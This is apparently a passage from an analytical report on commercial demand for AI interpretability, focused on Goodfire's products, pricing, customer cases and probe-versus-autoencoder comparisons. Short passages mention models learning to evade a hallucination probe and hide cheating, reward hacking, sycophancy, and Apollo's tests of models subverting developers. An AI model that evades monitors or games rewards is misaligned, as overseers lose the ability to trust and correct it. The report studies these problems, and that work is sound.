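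Legal requirements probably account for a larger share of the demand for explanations, but nobody has measured it. Work-Bench, an investor in Arthur, counts three of the five largest US banks among Arthur's customers. TruEra's customers included Standard Chartered and Zurich Insurance, but also the publisher HarperCollins, which has no loan refusals to explain. Even a bank might pay for explanations without a legal requirement, because it loses interest when a model wrongly refuses good borrowers. To separate these motives, a researcher would need to know how many explanations lenders and unregulated companies bought before and after a rule change, and the vendors don't publish that. The 2025 withdrawal would not suit such a study anyway, because lenders still had to give reasons afterwards.

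Companies have little legal reason to buy findings about model internals. A lender can write its refusal letters from feature attributions, and a deployer can keep its required logs without examining a model's activations. Interpretability companies therefore have to find customers who expect a practical benefit or who are cautious enough to buy more than regulators require.

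## What interpretability companies sell

Since its founding in June 2024, Goodfire has sold access to model features through an API, research projects staffed by its own people, and an AI agent that does the research on the customer's model. Its prices and changes of direction give some idea of who buys this kind of work. Much less is public about its smaller competitors.

### From $7 million to a $1.25 billion valuation

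Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) pitched the product to developers as a way to see inside their models, edit them, and spend less on retraining and rewording prompts by trial and error. In April 2025 the company raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of start-ups, puts Goodfire's valuation in that round at $200 million and says the round included Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, about six times the previous one.

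By then the pitch had a different audience. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the February funding round, describes a "model design environment" mainly for training and monitoring models more deliberately and for extracting scientific knowledge from models of biology or materials. Neither is much use to a company that sends text to someone else's model, such as the shop with the refund problem.

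Goodfire does not disclose its revenue. If investors had valued it at 22 times revenue, as Dynatrace did with Arize, it would have needed about $57 million in annual revenue. Investors may have cared little about current sales, though. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains Anthropic's investment by calling mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. His reason concerns the research, which could benefit Anthropic even if Goodfire sold very little.

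### How Ember worked

Goodfire released its first commercial product, Ember, in December 2024. It gave customers access to the features of two open-weight Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which ran on Goodfire's machines.

Goodfire did the expensive preparation. It ran text through each model, saved the activations and used them to train a sparse autoencoder. For each token, the autoencoder approximates the activations *x* as a sum:

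*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature on this token, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the sum match *x* as closely as possible while keeping almost all the *f* values at zero. A language model then labels the features.

Customers started by finding relevant labelled features. They could search by topic or similarity, or type a short description of the behaviour they wanted and have a function called Auto Steer choose features and settings. They could also supply two sets of conversations and ask which features distinguished them. For example, an engineer might supply 50 conversations in which an agent refused a late refund and 50 in which it granted one.

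The next step was to inspect those features in particular conversations. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build on AI models, describes a demonstration in which a Llama model promised to keep an email address confidential and then gave it out as soon as the presenter asked. The presenter could select a word in the reply and see which features were active at that word.

Ember steered the model by changing the strength of a feature, in effect replacing *x* with *x* + *ad*, where *a* sets the size and direction of the change. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could save the result as a variant of the model. They could also make other software react to a feature. In an example from Contrary Research, the program interrupts a reply when a feature for the Coca-Cola brand becomes active, adds information about a brand partnership to the prompt, and lets the model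 continue.

Choosing *a* was difficult because too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discussed the problem in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview from the second half of 2026. He attributed it to Ember pushing activations along straight lines when many concepts lie on curves. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. No day is represented there, so the model has to continue from activations it never normally produces. Goodfire now tries to steer along the curve.

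### Why Goodfire may have withdrawn it

Ember was publicly available only briefly. AI Engineer reports that Goodfire deprecated the demonstration and the programming interface in February 2026. Goodfire's launch post does not mention this and still includes an invitation to start using the interface. In its funding announcement the same month, Goodfire asked for "a few select design partners" who wanted custom models, so it seems to have moved from an open service to closer work with fewer organisations. Neither post gives a reason for the change.

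Usage of Goodfire's Ember was growing, which seems to count against the obvious explanation, weak demand. In August 2025 Contrary Research reported that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. Hundreds of researchers were using it, and more than 200 had already tried Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024. But such users can produce a lot of traffic without bringing in much money.

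Ember's terms would have kept revenue low even with keen customers. It cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, and each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran at this limit day and night would use 2.16 billion tokens in a 30-day month:

2,160 × $1.90 = $4,104 a month, or about $49,000 a year

The example shop, at 2.5 billion tokens a month, would have exceeded the limit. Goodfire may have raised the limit for large customers, but on the standard terms it would have needed about 1,150 customers running nonstop to reach $57 million a year. Contrary Research infers from the strict limits that computing power was the constraint, in which case more traffic would also have raised costs.

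The service also suited few application developers. Most use closed models, and Ember publicly supported only two open-weight models. Each additional model would have needed its own activations, autoencoder and labels, and customers who retrained a model would have changed the activations that the autoencoder was trained to describe. Ember also had free competition from Goodfire itself, which announced open-source autoencoders for both Llama models in January 2025.

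Meanwhile, its researchers were moving away from the view of how models work that Ember relied on. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single number for its strength. Balsam now expects to use several tools, including one that gives each feature several numbers, which can represent a position on a curve as well as a strength. Keeping Ember up to date might have meant rebuilding it.

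These explanations could all be true, and the closure alone doesn't show which mattered most. It is some evidence against strong demand from application developers, because Goodfire would have had good reason to add models and raise the limits if many of them had been paying and asking for more. But it doesn't prove that developers had no interest in the internal causes of a model's behavior, since most could not have used Ember on the models they were running.

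### An agent that studies the customer's model

Goodfire opened early access to its current product, Silico, in April 2026. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers Silico to companies that train or fine-tune models of any kind, including language, biology and robotics models. Silico began as an internal tool that sped up Goodfire's research.

The customer gives Silico a research goal. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes how the agent plans experiments, runs them across several machines, monitors them and returns results the customer can inspect. The agent can use probes, sparse autoencoders, causal tests and data attribution, which traces a behaviour to training examples. Balsam compares the user's role to that of a professor supervising a hundred graduate students.

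Suppose the shop has fine-tuned an open-weight model for its refund agent and asks why the agent grants late refunds. Silico might proceed as follows:

1. It collects conversations in which the agent did and did not grant a late refund, and saves the activations.
2. It lists possible causes, such as miscounting the days, giving in to persistence or copying a pattern in the fine-tuning data.
3. It trains a probe for the missed deadline and tests it on new conversations.
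4. It steers the features that might be responsible and reruns the conversations.
5. It tries to disprove the best explanation, for instance by steering random features by the same amount.
6. It reports the result with the code and data, and might propose removing particular training examples.

Any competent researcher could follow these steps, but each involves choices that are easy to get wrong. Goodfire's researchers wrote the agent's instructions and tools by hand, and Balsam says users notice the difference in the questions it asks. The agent itself runs on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Goodfire's customers can't inspect the models they are using to study others.

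Silico is also useful to people who have no interest in explaining how models work. At a one-day internal event, Goodfire's staff used it to build an audio model and classifiers for biological risks, and Balsam says the company has several times removed half of a model's parameters without reducing its performance. Two of the early users he names, Baseten and Prime Intellect, are businesses that run or train models. Baseten is studying how to reduce the memory a model needs during long conversations, and Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training. Subscriptions to Silico are therefore evidence of demand for faster research on models, but only some are evidence of demand for understanding models.

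### What the three offers cost

| Offer | Price | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Ember | $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens | The customer's engineers |
| Silico | $1,000 per seat per month | An agent, supervised by the customer |
| Staffed engagement | Can reach seven figures | Goodfire's researchers |

The figures for Silico and staffed work come from The Cognitive Revolution. A $1 million engagement brings in as much revenue as 83 Silico seats do in a year. List prices are only a guide for larger customers, because Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* leaves the details to each customer's order form.

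Silico's subscription includes credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, depending on their size, at roughly $23 to $46 each. Customers can exchange credits for time on Goodfire's graphics processors or connect their own machines at no extra charge. New subscribers were paying half price for two months when the interview came out. Goodfire also offers grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

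Balsam said Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price" and hoped to lower the price as the agent became more efficient. The price is therefore a poor guide to the research's value to customers or the cost of supplying it. Goodfire may be accepting thin margins to attract users, as Langfuse does with its free version, or it may doubt that many teams would pay more.

A cheaper tool can still make a diagnosis worthwhile for a small customer. With late refunds blocked in code, a finding about the lamp was worth $4,800 a year to the open-weight user, too little to cover a $10,000 diagnosis. If the shop instead bought one month of Silico for $1,000 and an engineer spent 30 hours on the work at $100 an hour, the diagnosis would cost $4,000 and pay for itself within the year. If the engineer needed 80 hours, it would cost $9,000 and the shop would lose money again. Most of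 the cost is the engineer's time, so an agent that needed less supervision would help a customer this small much more than a discount on Silico.

### Investors, partners and paying customers

Goodfire has well-known organisations around it, but their names don't show how much it sells.

| Organisation | Relationship with Goodfire | Does it pay for tools or research? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investor | Not stated |
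| Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft | Partners | Not stated |
| Rakuten, Apollo Research, Haize Labs | Early partners for Ember | Not stated |
| Baseten, Prime Intellect | Early users of Silico | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Goodfire's researchers assess its models | Not stated |

Anthropic's investment is not a purchase, and a research partner may contribute only data, a model or staff time. For example, the non-profit Arc Institute built a DNA model called Evo 2, and its co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from it. The institute clearly valued the findings, but this doesn't show that it paid for them. Scientific partners also hope to learn about genes or diseases from a model that works well, whereas the shop wants to repair a faulty one.

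Goodfire's *Customer Stories* went further, saying that companies were already using Ember to deploy AI systems in production. In Balsam's interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, said that Goodfire had made seven-figure deals with very large companies that had valuable questions to answer. Balsam did not dispute this and said that Goodfire would keep sending its researchers to work with enterprise customers. Neither named the buyers or said how many there were. The number matters because one such deal would show serious demand from only one company, while 57 a year would justify Goodfire's valuation at Arize's multiple.

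Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is particularly hard to classify. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but the quoted terms mention no fee, and OpenAI had publicly committed to admitting outside assessors. OpenAI may have wanted to keep that commitment, to get Goodfire's findings (as the acquisition talks would suggest), or both.

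### Who the buyers seem to be

Goodfire's first product was for developers who use models, and its current one is for teams that train them. This change fits the earlier calculation of when a diagnosis is worth its cost. With a few hundred million dollars in funding, Goodfire could afford to test several markets, and it appears to have found teams that train models more promising.

Large companies may have paid for the staffed projects because they badly wanted to know what was happening inside their models, or because the tools were too immature for anyone but Goodfire's researchers to use. The need for expert help would keep most smaller buyers out of the market regardless of their interest. If that is the main obstacle, an agent like Silico should bring in many smaller teams as it improves. If it gets much better and cheaper but sales stay with a handful of large laboratories, lack of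 interest becomes the more likely reason that smaller teams aren't buying.

Another, less commercial reason for the move to an agent is that agents only recently became good enough to do this work. Balsam says no person can keep all of a large model in mind, but groups of agents can divide up the problem, check the pieces and pass on a summary. Goodfire could not have sold a useful version of this in 2024, regardless of demand.

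### Smaller companies

Guide Labs builds interpretability into the model during training. Its open-weight model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, represents part of its computation as named concepts, so users can see which ones contributed to an answer and strengthen or weaken them. The company reports that the model has about 90% of the capability of comparable models. The effect of this gap depends on the test. If a comparable model answers 70% of questions correctly and Steerling-8B answers 63%, its error rate is 37% instead of 30%, which is almost a quarter higher.

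A shop would be worse off with a refund agent that made a quarter more errors, unless the agent's explanations helped to remove those errors. Sales of such a model would be unusually good evidence that buyers want to understand the models they use, because they would be giving up performance to do so.

Tilde and Wisent started with products more like Ember. Tilde, which has raised $8 million, released tools for steering models with sparse autoencoders one week before Ember came out. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, it had shifted towards infrastructure that makes such autoencoders cheaper to train. Its likely customers are other interpretability researchers, a much smaller group than the developers who might want to steer a model. Wisent, which had raised no more than £500,000, compares a model's activations on small sets of good and bad examples and uses the difference to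 filter or change the model's behaviour, without a large autoencoder. This method takes minutes to set up but reveals less about the cause of the behaviour. A customer who only wants the bad behaviour to stop might well prefer it.

CTGT also changes the behaviour of open-weight models through their activations, which is closer to selling control over models than explanations of them. It attracted attention in 2025 by removing political censorship from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

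Other companies use interpretability to develop other products. Reticular applies sparse autoencoders to a protein model and has steered it towards structures with chosen properties, such as the amount of surface exposed to water. Leap Labs began with tools for interpreting models and later turned to finding patterns in scientific data. Martian studies how models work, but its main product is a router, which can save customers money by sending each request to a model predicted to give a good answer at a low price.

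Contrary Research names no customers for Tilde, Reticular or Wisent, and none of these seven smaller companies is known to publish its revenue. Apart from Steerling-8B, their products date from 2025 or earlier. Companies this small can change course or close within months, so it is uncertain which of those older products were still on sale in December 2026. Two of the seven, Tilde and Leap Labs, had already moved away from their original products, and so had Goodfire. Start-ups in every industry change products, but these changes suggest that selling explanations of models to ordinary developers was harder than the founders had hoped.

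### Free tools and in-house teams

A researcher who knows the methods can do much of this work without paying any of these companies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes free interpretability software, and Goodfire's own autoencoders cover the two models that Ember supported. The remaining cost is mostly computing. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 GB, which just fits on two 80 GB graphics processors. If each rents for $2.50 an hour, a 20-hour experiment costs $100. Goodfire's products save such a researcher time but provide little that is unavailable elsewhere.

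People without that experience can now ask a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to run the free software for them. Balsam argues that Silico is better at choosing experiments, handles models with more than a trillion parameters and keeps long projects on track, but describes its advantage in choosing experiments as qualitative and hopes to find ways to measure it. Until someone does, buyers have to rely on a trial or other users' opinions, and those who can't judge an explanation will find it just as hard to judge the agent that produced it.

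The largest potential customers have their own researchers. Balsam says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to decide when to restrict a request. This in-house use is demand for methods that read activations, but it brings outside vendors no revenue and puts pressure on them to show practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress.

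An outside company can still offer these laboratories an independent check, extra staff or a technique they lack. Smaller model developers may be better customers, since many of them own weights worth studying but can't afford a research team. A Silico seat costs $12,000 a year, far less than hiring a researcher, though someone on the customer's staff must still understand the results and decide what to change.

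## What customers have used model internals for

Goodfire has published accounts of its work with several named organisations, which are more informative than a list of partners. The work covers cheaper detection, scientific discovery, better training, and explaining unexpected behaviour. A buyer might pay well for any of these, but the purchase counts as demand for understanding only if the buyer is paying for findings that cheaper methods could not have supplied.

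### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company with 44 million monthly users in Japan, runs AI agents that people write to in Japanese and English. Some messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten wanted a filter to remove these details before they reached the companies that supply its models. The filter had to be cheap to run, because it would read every message, and it had to catch nearly all of these details. For privacy reasons, the engineers couldn't train it on real customers' messages, so they used messages generated by a language model.

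Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 research post with authors from both companies, describes the method. Each message goes to a second model, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, running alongside the model that answers the customer. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the activations of one middle layer. A small classifier uses the strengths of these features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of them.

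The probe reads the second model, so the method works even when the main model is closed, but Rakuten can't use it to explain why its agent behaves as it does.

The probe had an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines the share of real items found with the share of flags that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data. If the two shares were equal in each case, the probe would miss 40 out of 1,000 items and the prompted model would miss 490. The model's activations evidently held information that prompting did not bring out.

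Larger models used as LLM judges did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. The range in the customer story is 15 to 500 times. The lower figure is the relevant one, because a company has no reason to pay for an expensive judge if it can use a cheap one. Both judges date from 2025, so the ratio may be different now.

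Even a tenfold cut in the cost of scoring traffic can be worth more than a diagnosis. The example shop would pay $2,500 a month for an LLM judge to score all its traffic. A probe at a tenth of that price would save $27,000 a year. That is almost twice what the finding about the lamp was worth to the open-weight user before the shop blocked late refunds in code. This assumes that the shop wanted to score everything and that a probe could judge refunds as well as it detects phone numbers.

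The researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to find personal data directly, as a cheaper alternative to probes. It found as many items as the sparse-autoencoder probe when an item's boundaries had to match exactly, and more when covering half of the item was enough. Goodfire and Rakuten's researchers concede that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argue that probes are easier to extend. A company that already runs the second model can add a probe for medical details, for example, at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing probes, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs more training or a second classifier alongside it.

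That is a sensible reason to choose probes, but it has little to do with understanding a model. The closest thing to understanding here is that engineers can inspect the features a probe uses to check that it responds to addresses and not to some quirk of the made-up messages. Rakuten may have valued this, but the post attributes the decision to deploy to the probe's cost and its accuracy on real messages, and mentions only in passing that the features looked interpretable. Neither account mentions a fee, but if Rakuten did pay, it seems to have bought a cheaper classifier.

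### From a blood test to a list of biomarkers

Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, wanted to know which signals in blood its model was using to detect Alzheimer's disease. The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA sequences and their methylation, the pattern of chemical tags that help control which genes are active. With an added classifier trained on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, it could distinguish patients from healthy people. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company had thousands of possible biomarkers and had to decide which were worth studying in its laboratory.

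The blood samples contain short pieces of DNA that cells release when they die. According to the review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the most common length is 167 base pairs, about the length that wraps around one nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells store DNA. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire's researchers expected methylation to matter most.

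Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how its researchers reached a different answer. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades accurately represented both the methylation and the length of each piece, but they didn't show whether the classifier used either one. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with length.

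They then tried to make the diagnosis without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven statistics about the lengths of the pieces, such as the median and the share that were unusually short, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were chosen at least 90 times. With these 11 statistics, they could make a diagnosis using a simple formula that a biologist could read.

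The next table shows how this formula and the alternatives performed on 25 people from a separate study. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signals used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the DNA pieces | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
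| Type of cell the pieces came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Length did best of the three, but 25 people are too few to show that it is the best predictor. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. Goodfire also warns that length may reflect how the data were collected rather than real biology, since a model can rely on either.

No outside group has validated the results yet. The 25 people came from a different study, but the same team analysed their data. According to Goodfire's customer story, laboratory tests are under way and a publication is forthcoming. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, repeats the finding about length but reports no independent test. It also describes a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. A good result would support the model as a diagnostic tool, but it wouldn't show that these 11 numbers are good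 biomarkers.

Prima Mente could have found the signal with either of two simpler methods, but both depend on someone first suspecting that the lengths of DNA pieces matter. Cancer researchers already use these lengths to detect tumours, and anyone could have calculated the same 2,478 statistics without examining the model's internals. Someone could also have changed the lengths in the input and checked whether the diagnosis changed. But the researchers studying the model suspected methylation, and examining the internals seems to have given them the idea of looking at length. To confirm that, a second team would have to work on the same data without access to the activations, and nobody has reported such a comparison.

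A finding like this can be worth far more to a laboratory than to a shop. If testing one biomarker cost $5,000 (an invented figure) and the finding spared Prima Mente 50 fruitless tests, it would save $250,000. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer and sent researchers to work in its team, but doesn't mention a fee. Prima Mente had a little over two dozen employees when GEN wrote about it, so it may have contributed mostly the model and the data rather than money.

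### Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft

Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute on the DNA model Evo 2 has been peer reviewed. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* says the results appeared in *Nature* and that the model's features correspond to biological concepts, including the structure and function of sequences. The researchers also found that the model had in effect learned how species are related, because its representations laid out the tree of life as a geometric shape. These findings are directly about a model's internals, but they are research results, and it is unclear whether anyone bought them.

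Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports better results than earlier methods on 839,000 variants and has published predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public archive. The method builds an explanation into each prediction. A clinic could want it for its accuracy, its explanations or both. Telling these motives apart would require a comparison with an equally accurate predictor that gave no explanations.

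Microsoft's case is empty so far. Goodfire named it as a partner in the February 2026 funding announcement but described no joint project.

### Training against hallucinations

Goodfire also uses internal signals to change how a model learns. The company reports on its website that it cut a language model's hallucinations by 58% with no loss on standard benchmarks, at about one-ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using an LLM judge. It names no customer, so this is a company demonstration. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of Goodfire's founders, calls the work a first proof of concept.

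The loop starts with a probe that detects hallucinations from the model's activations. During further training, the model answers questions and the probe scores the answers. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then adjusts the model to give more answers that the probe rates as sound. The process repeats with the adjusted model. Once the model is in use, the same probe can also steer it away from hallucinations as it writes.

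The saving matters because training requires so many scores. Scoring 10 million answers with an LLM judge would cost $50,000 at the example shop's price of half a cent each. At a ninetieth of that price, it would cost about $560. A developer could use the difference to score more answers or repeat the training with other settings. However, the 90-fold figure applies to each intervention, not to the whole project, which also includes training the probe and the model.

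The model may learn to evade the probe. Training rewards a low hallucination score, which the model can get by making fewer false claims or by representing false claims in a way the probe doesn't detect. *Don't Fight Backprop* raises this concern and refers to earlier results from OpenAI on models that learned to hide their cheating. A developer can reduce the risk by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training can't change. The developer should still measure the final hallucination rate with a method that wasn't used in training.

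This works without anyone knowing why the model hallucinates. The probe measures hallucination with little compute, and the buyer gets a more truthful model. Similarly, in another demonstration on Goodfire's website, a model that designs materials received feedback from its own internals and produced about 30% more viable candidates. Model developers might pay a good deal for such results, but the purchase would show demand for better training rather than for explanations of model behavior.

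Some repairs do start with an explanation. The podcast Latent Space, in an interview with Goodfire staff, describes the later stages of training as the first big opportunity for the company's tools. Faults it mentions include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task properly). An engineer has to locate such a fault before removing it precisely. Goodfire also reports having traced a robotics team's unstable robot behaviour to fragile internal features. This sounds much like the lamp problem, but Goodfire doesn't name the team or give any figures.

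### OpenAI's talks and its agreement

The most important possible customer is OpenAI, which announced an agreement with Goodfire in 2026. The two companies also held acquisition talks that year, though these are known only from press reports.

The Information reported that the price could exceed $5 billion and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who spoke with Goodfire in the summer. OpenAI's staff were investigating the security breaches at the time, which suggests the breaches prompted the talks, or at least made them more urgent. Mowshowitz, summarising the report, writes that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a deal.

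The $5 billion price would have been four times Goodfire's valuation in February. At the price-to-revenue ratio Dynatrace paid for Arize, it would correspond to about $227 million in annual revenue, or roughly 19,000 Silico seats. Goodfire almost certainly sells far less than that, so OpenAI must have been considering a price for Goodfire's staff and methods, and what they might achieve later.

A second article suggests that the interest was in Goodfire's staff. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the talks concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The breaches could still be a motive, since a company may want a researcher's ideas because it hopes to understand its models, but Altman's interest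 in Cammarata's work makes it harder to treat the $5 billion as the value of a diagnosis.

On 16 November, *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026) covered the report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other assessors (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) the same day. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs for OpenAI's researchers, work on alignment, and publish some of what it learns.

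The announcement doesn't present this work as a response to the breaches, and OpenAI had other reasons to let outsiders in. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after details of one of the security incidents had become public and Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme. Critics told NPR that the new programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

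Restrictions like these could hamper debugging as well as oversight. If a training run starts to produce odd behaviour, the quickest way to find the cause may be to ask the engineer who changed the data the week before. Without that conversation, Goodfire could spend days analysing activations to find something a colleague already knew.

Goodfire's role also differs from that of the other assessors. It is there mainly to help with OpenAI's safety work, while Apollo Research and METR are there mainly to check it. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. If OpenAI wanted only to reassure the public, it could have used just the other three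 assessors, so its choice of Goodfire is some evidence that it expects findings about internals to be useful, whether or not it pays for them.

### Which cases pass the test

| Case | Use | Compared with | Reported by | Payment | Demand for understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Cheaper detection | LLM judges, fine-tuned classifier | Goodfire and Rakuten staff | Not stated | No |
| Prima Mente | Scientific discovery | Methylation, cell type | Goodfire, GEN | Not stated | Probably, if it paid |
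| Arc Institute | Scientific discovery | No alternative described | Goodfire, *Nature* | Not stated | Research interest |
| Mayo Clinic | Scientific discovery | Earlier predictors | Goodfire | Not stated | Unclear |
| Hallucinations | Better training | LLM judge, on cost | Goodfire | No customer named | No |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | Explaining unexpected behaviour | Not a direct comparison | Ai2 | Not stated | Interest, but no known purchase |
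| OpenAI | Better training, explaining unexpected behaviour | No results yet | OpenAI, The Information | Not stated | Probably, if it pays |

No one has disclosed a payment for any of these cases, so none fully meets the test. The seven-figure deals mentioned in the interview about Silico may or may not include some of these organisations.

Leaving payment aside, Prima Mente comes closest. It had a specific question about its model, the answer could change which experiments it ran, and the researchers first guessed wrong. But it was studying a model of blood samples, and its question was ultimately about Alzheimer's disease, so its interest is weak evidence of whether a company with a faulty customer-service agent would pay to examine the agent's internals.

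In the Olmo 3 investigation, Goodfire traced part of an unwanted change in behaviour to individual training examples. Ai2 describes Goodfire as using materials that Ai2 publishes for everyone, so Goodfire may have chosen the project to demonstrate its methods. A cheaper method might also have found many of the same examples. Once Ai2 knew which behaviour had got worse, an LLM judge could have searched the data for cases in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request. Checking 200,000 examples at half a cent each would cost $1,000. A judge would be less help with a change that nobody had noticed or could describe, and Goodfire's approach would be more useful for predicting such changes before training.

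OpenAI looked for outside help with a serious problem even though it had full access to its models and its own interpretability researchers. A diagnosis should be worth the most to buyers like OpenAI, which can also retrain their models. It remains unknown whether OpenAI's logs and behavioural tests had failed to explain the breaches, and whether Goodfire's findings will change anything OpenAI does.

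### The projects nobody publishes

Almost all the detail about these cases comes from Goodfire, which has little reason to publish a project that failed. If it had taken on 30 projects and published the best five, an outsider couldn't tell whether the other 25 had failed or were successes that the customers wanted to keep private.

The published accounts include some unfavorable details. The Rakuten post includes a fine-tuned classifier that did as well as the probe or better, and the Alzheimer's post includes its wide confidence intervals. But a project with a mixed result is more likely to be published than one with no result, such as a month spent on features unrelated to the customer's problem.

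Customers also influence which cases are published, and this may hide some of the best evidence of demand for understanding. A biology company and its supplier both gain from announcing a new biomarker, but a bank would gain nothing from a case study about its agent giving customers false information, even if Goodfire had found the cause in a week. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often projects succeed and understate how many set out to explain a fault.

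Repeat business would be more informative about demand than further success stories. Rakuten's filter was running in 2025 on Goodfire's Ember platform, which Goodfire seems to have withdrawn from public use in February 2026. The filter needs only an open-weight model, the autoencoder and a small classifier, so Rakuten could have kept using it without Ember, but neither company has said whether it did. OpenAI will have to decide whether to continue with Goodfire when the first phase of its assessments ends. By then its researchers will have had time to compare Goodfire's findings with what they could find themselves, so a paid extension would be stronger evidence of demand than anything Goodfire has published so far.

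## Tests of internals-based methods against cheaper alternatives

Goodfire's customers had problems to solve and little reason to try every cheaper method first. Controlled comparisons better show whether access to a model's internals gives a buyer something that prompting, fine-tuning or an LLM judge does not. In these comparisons, simple probes have done well as detectors that are cheap to run. Sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse than simpler methods when researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect or change, but they look more useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for.

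### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary probe on the raw activations with probes limited to a few autoencoder features. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A probe with one feature couldn't fit the training data at all. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

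According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with new inputs. It didn't, partly because an autoencoder only approximates the activations. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the approximation instead of the original activations, that probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the approximation had evidently lost information that the task needed.

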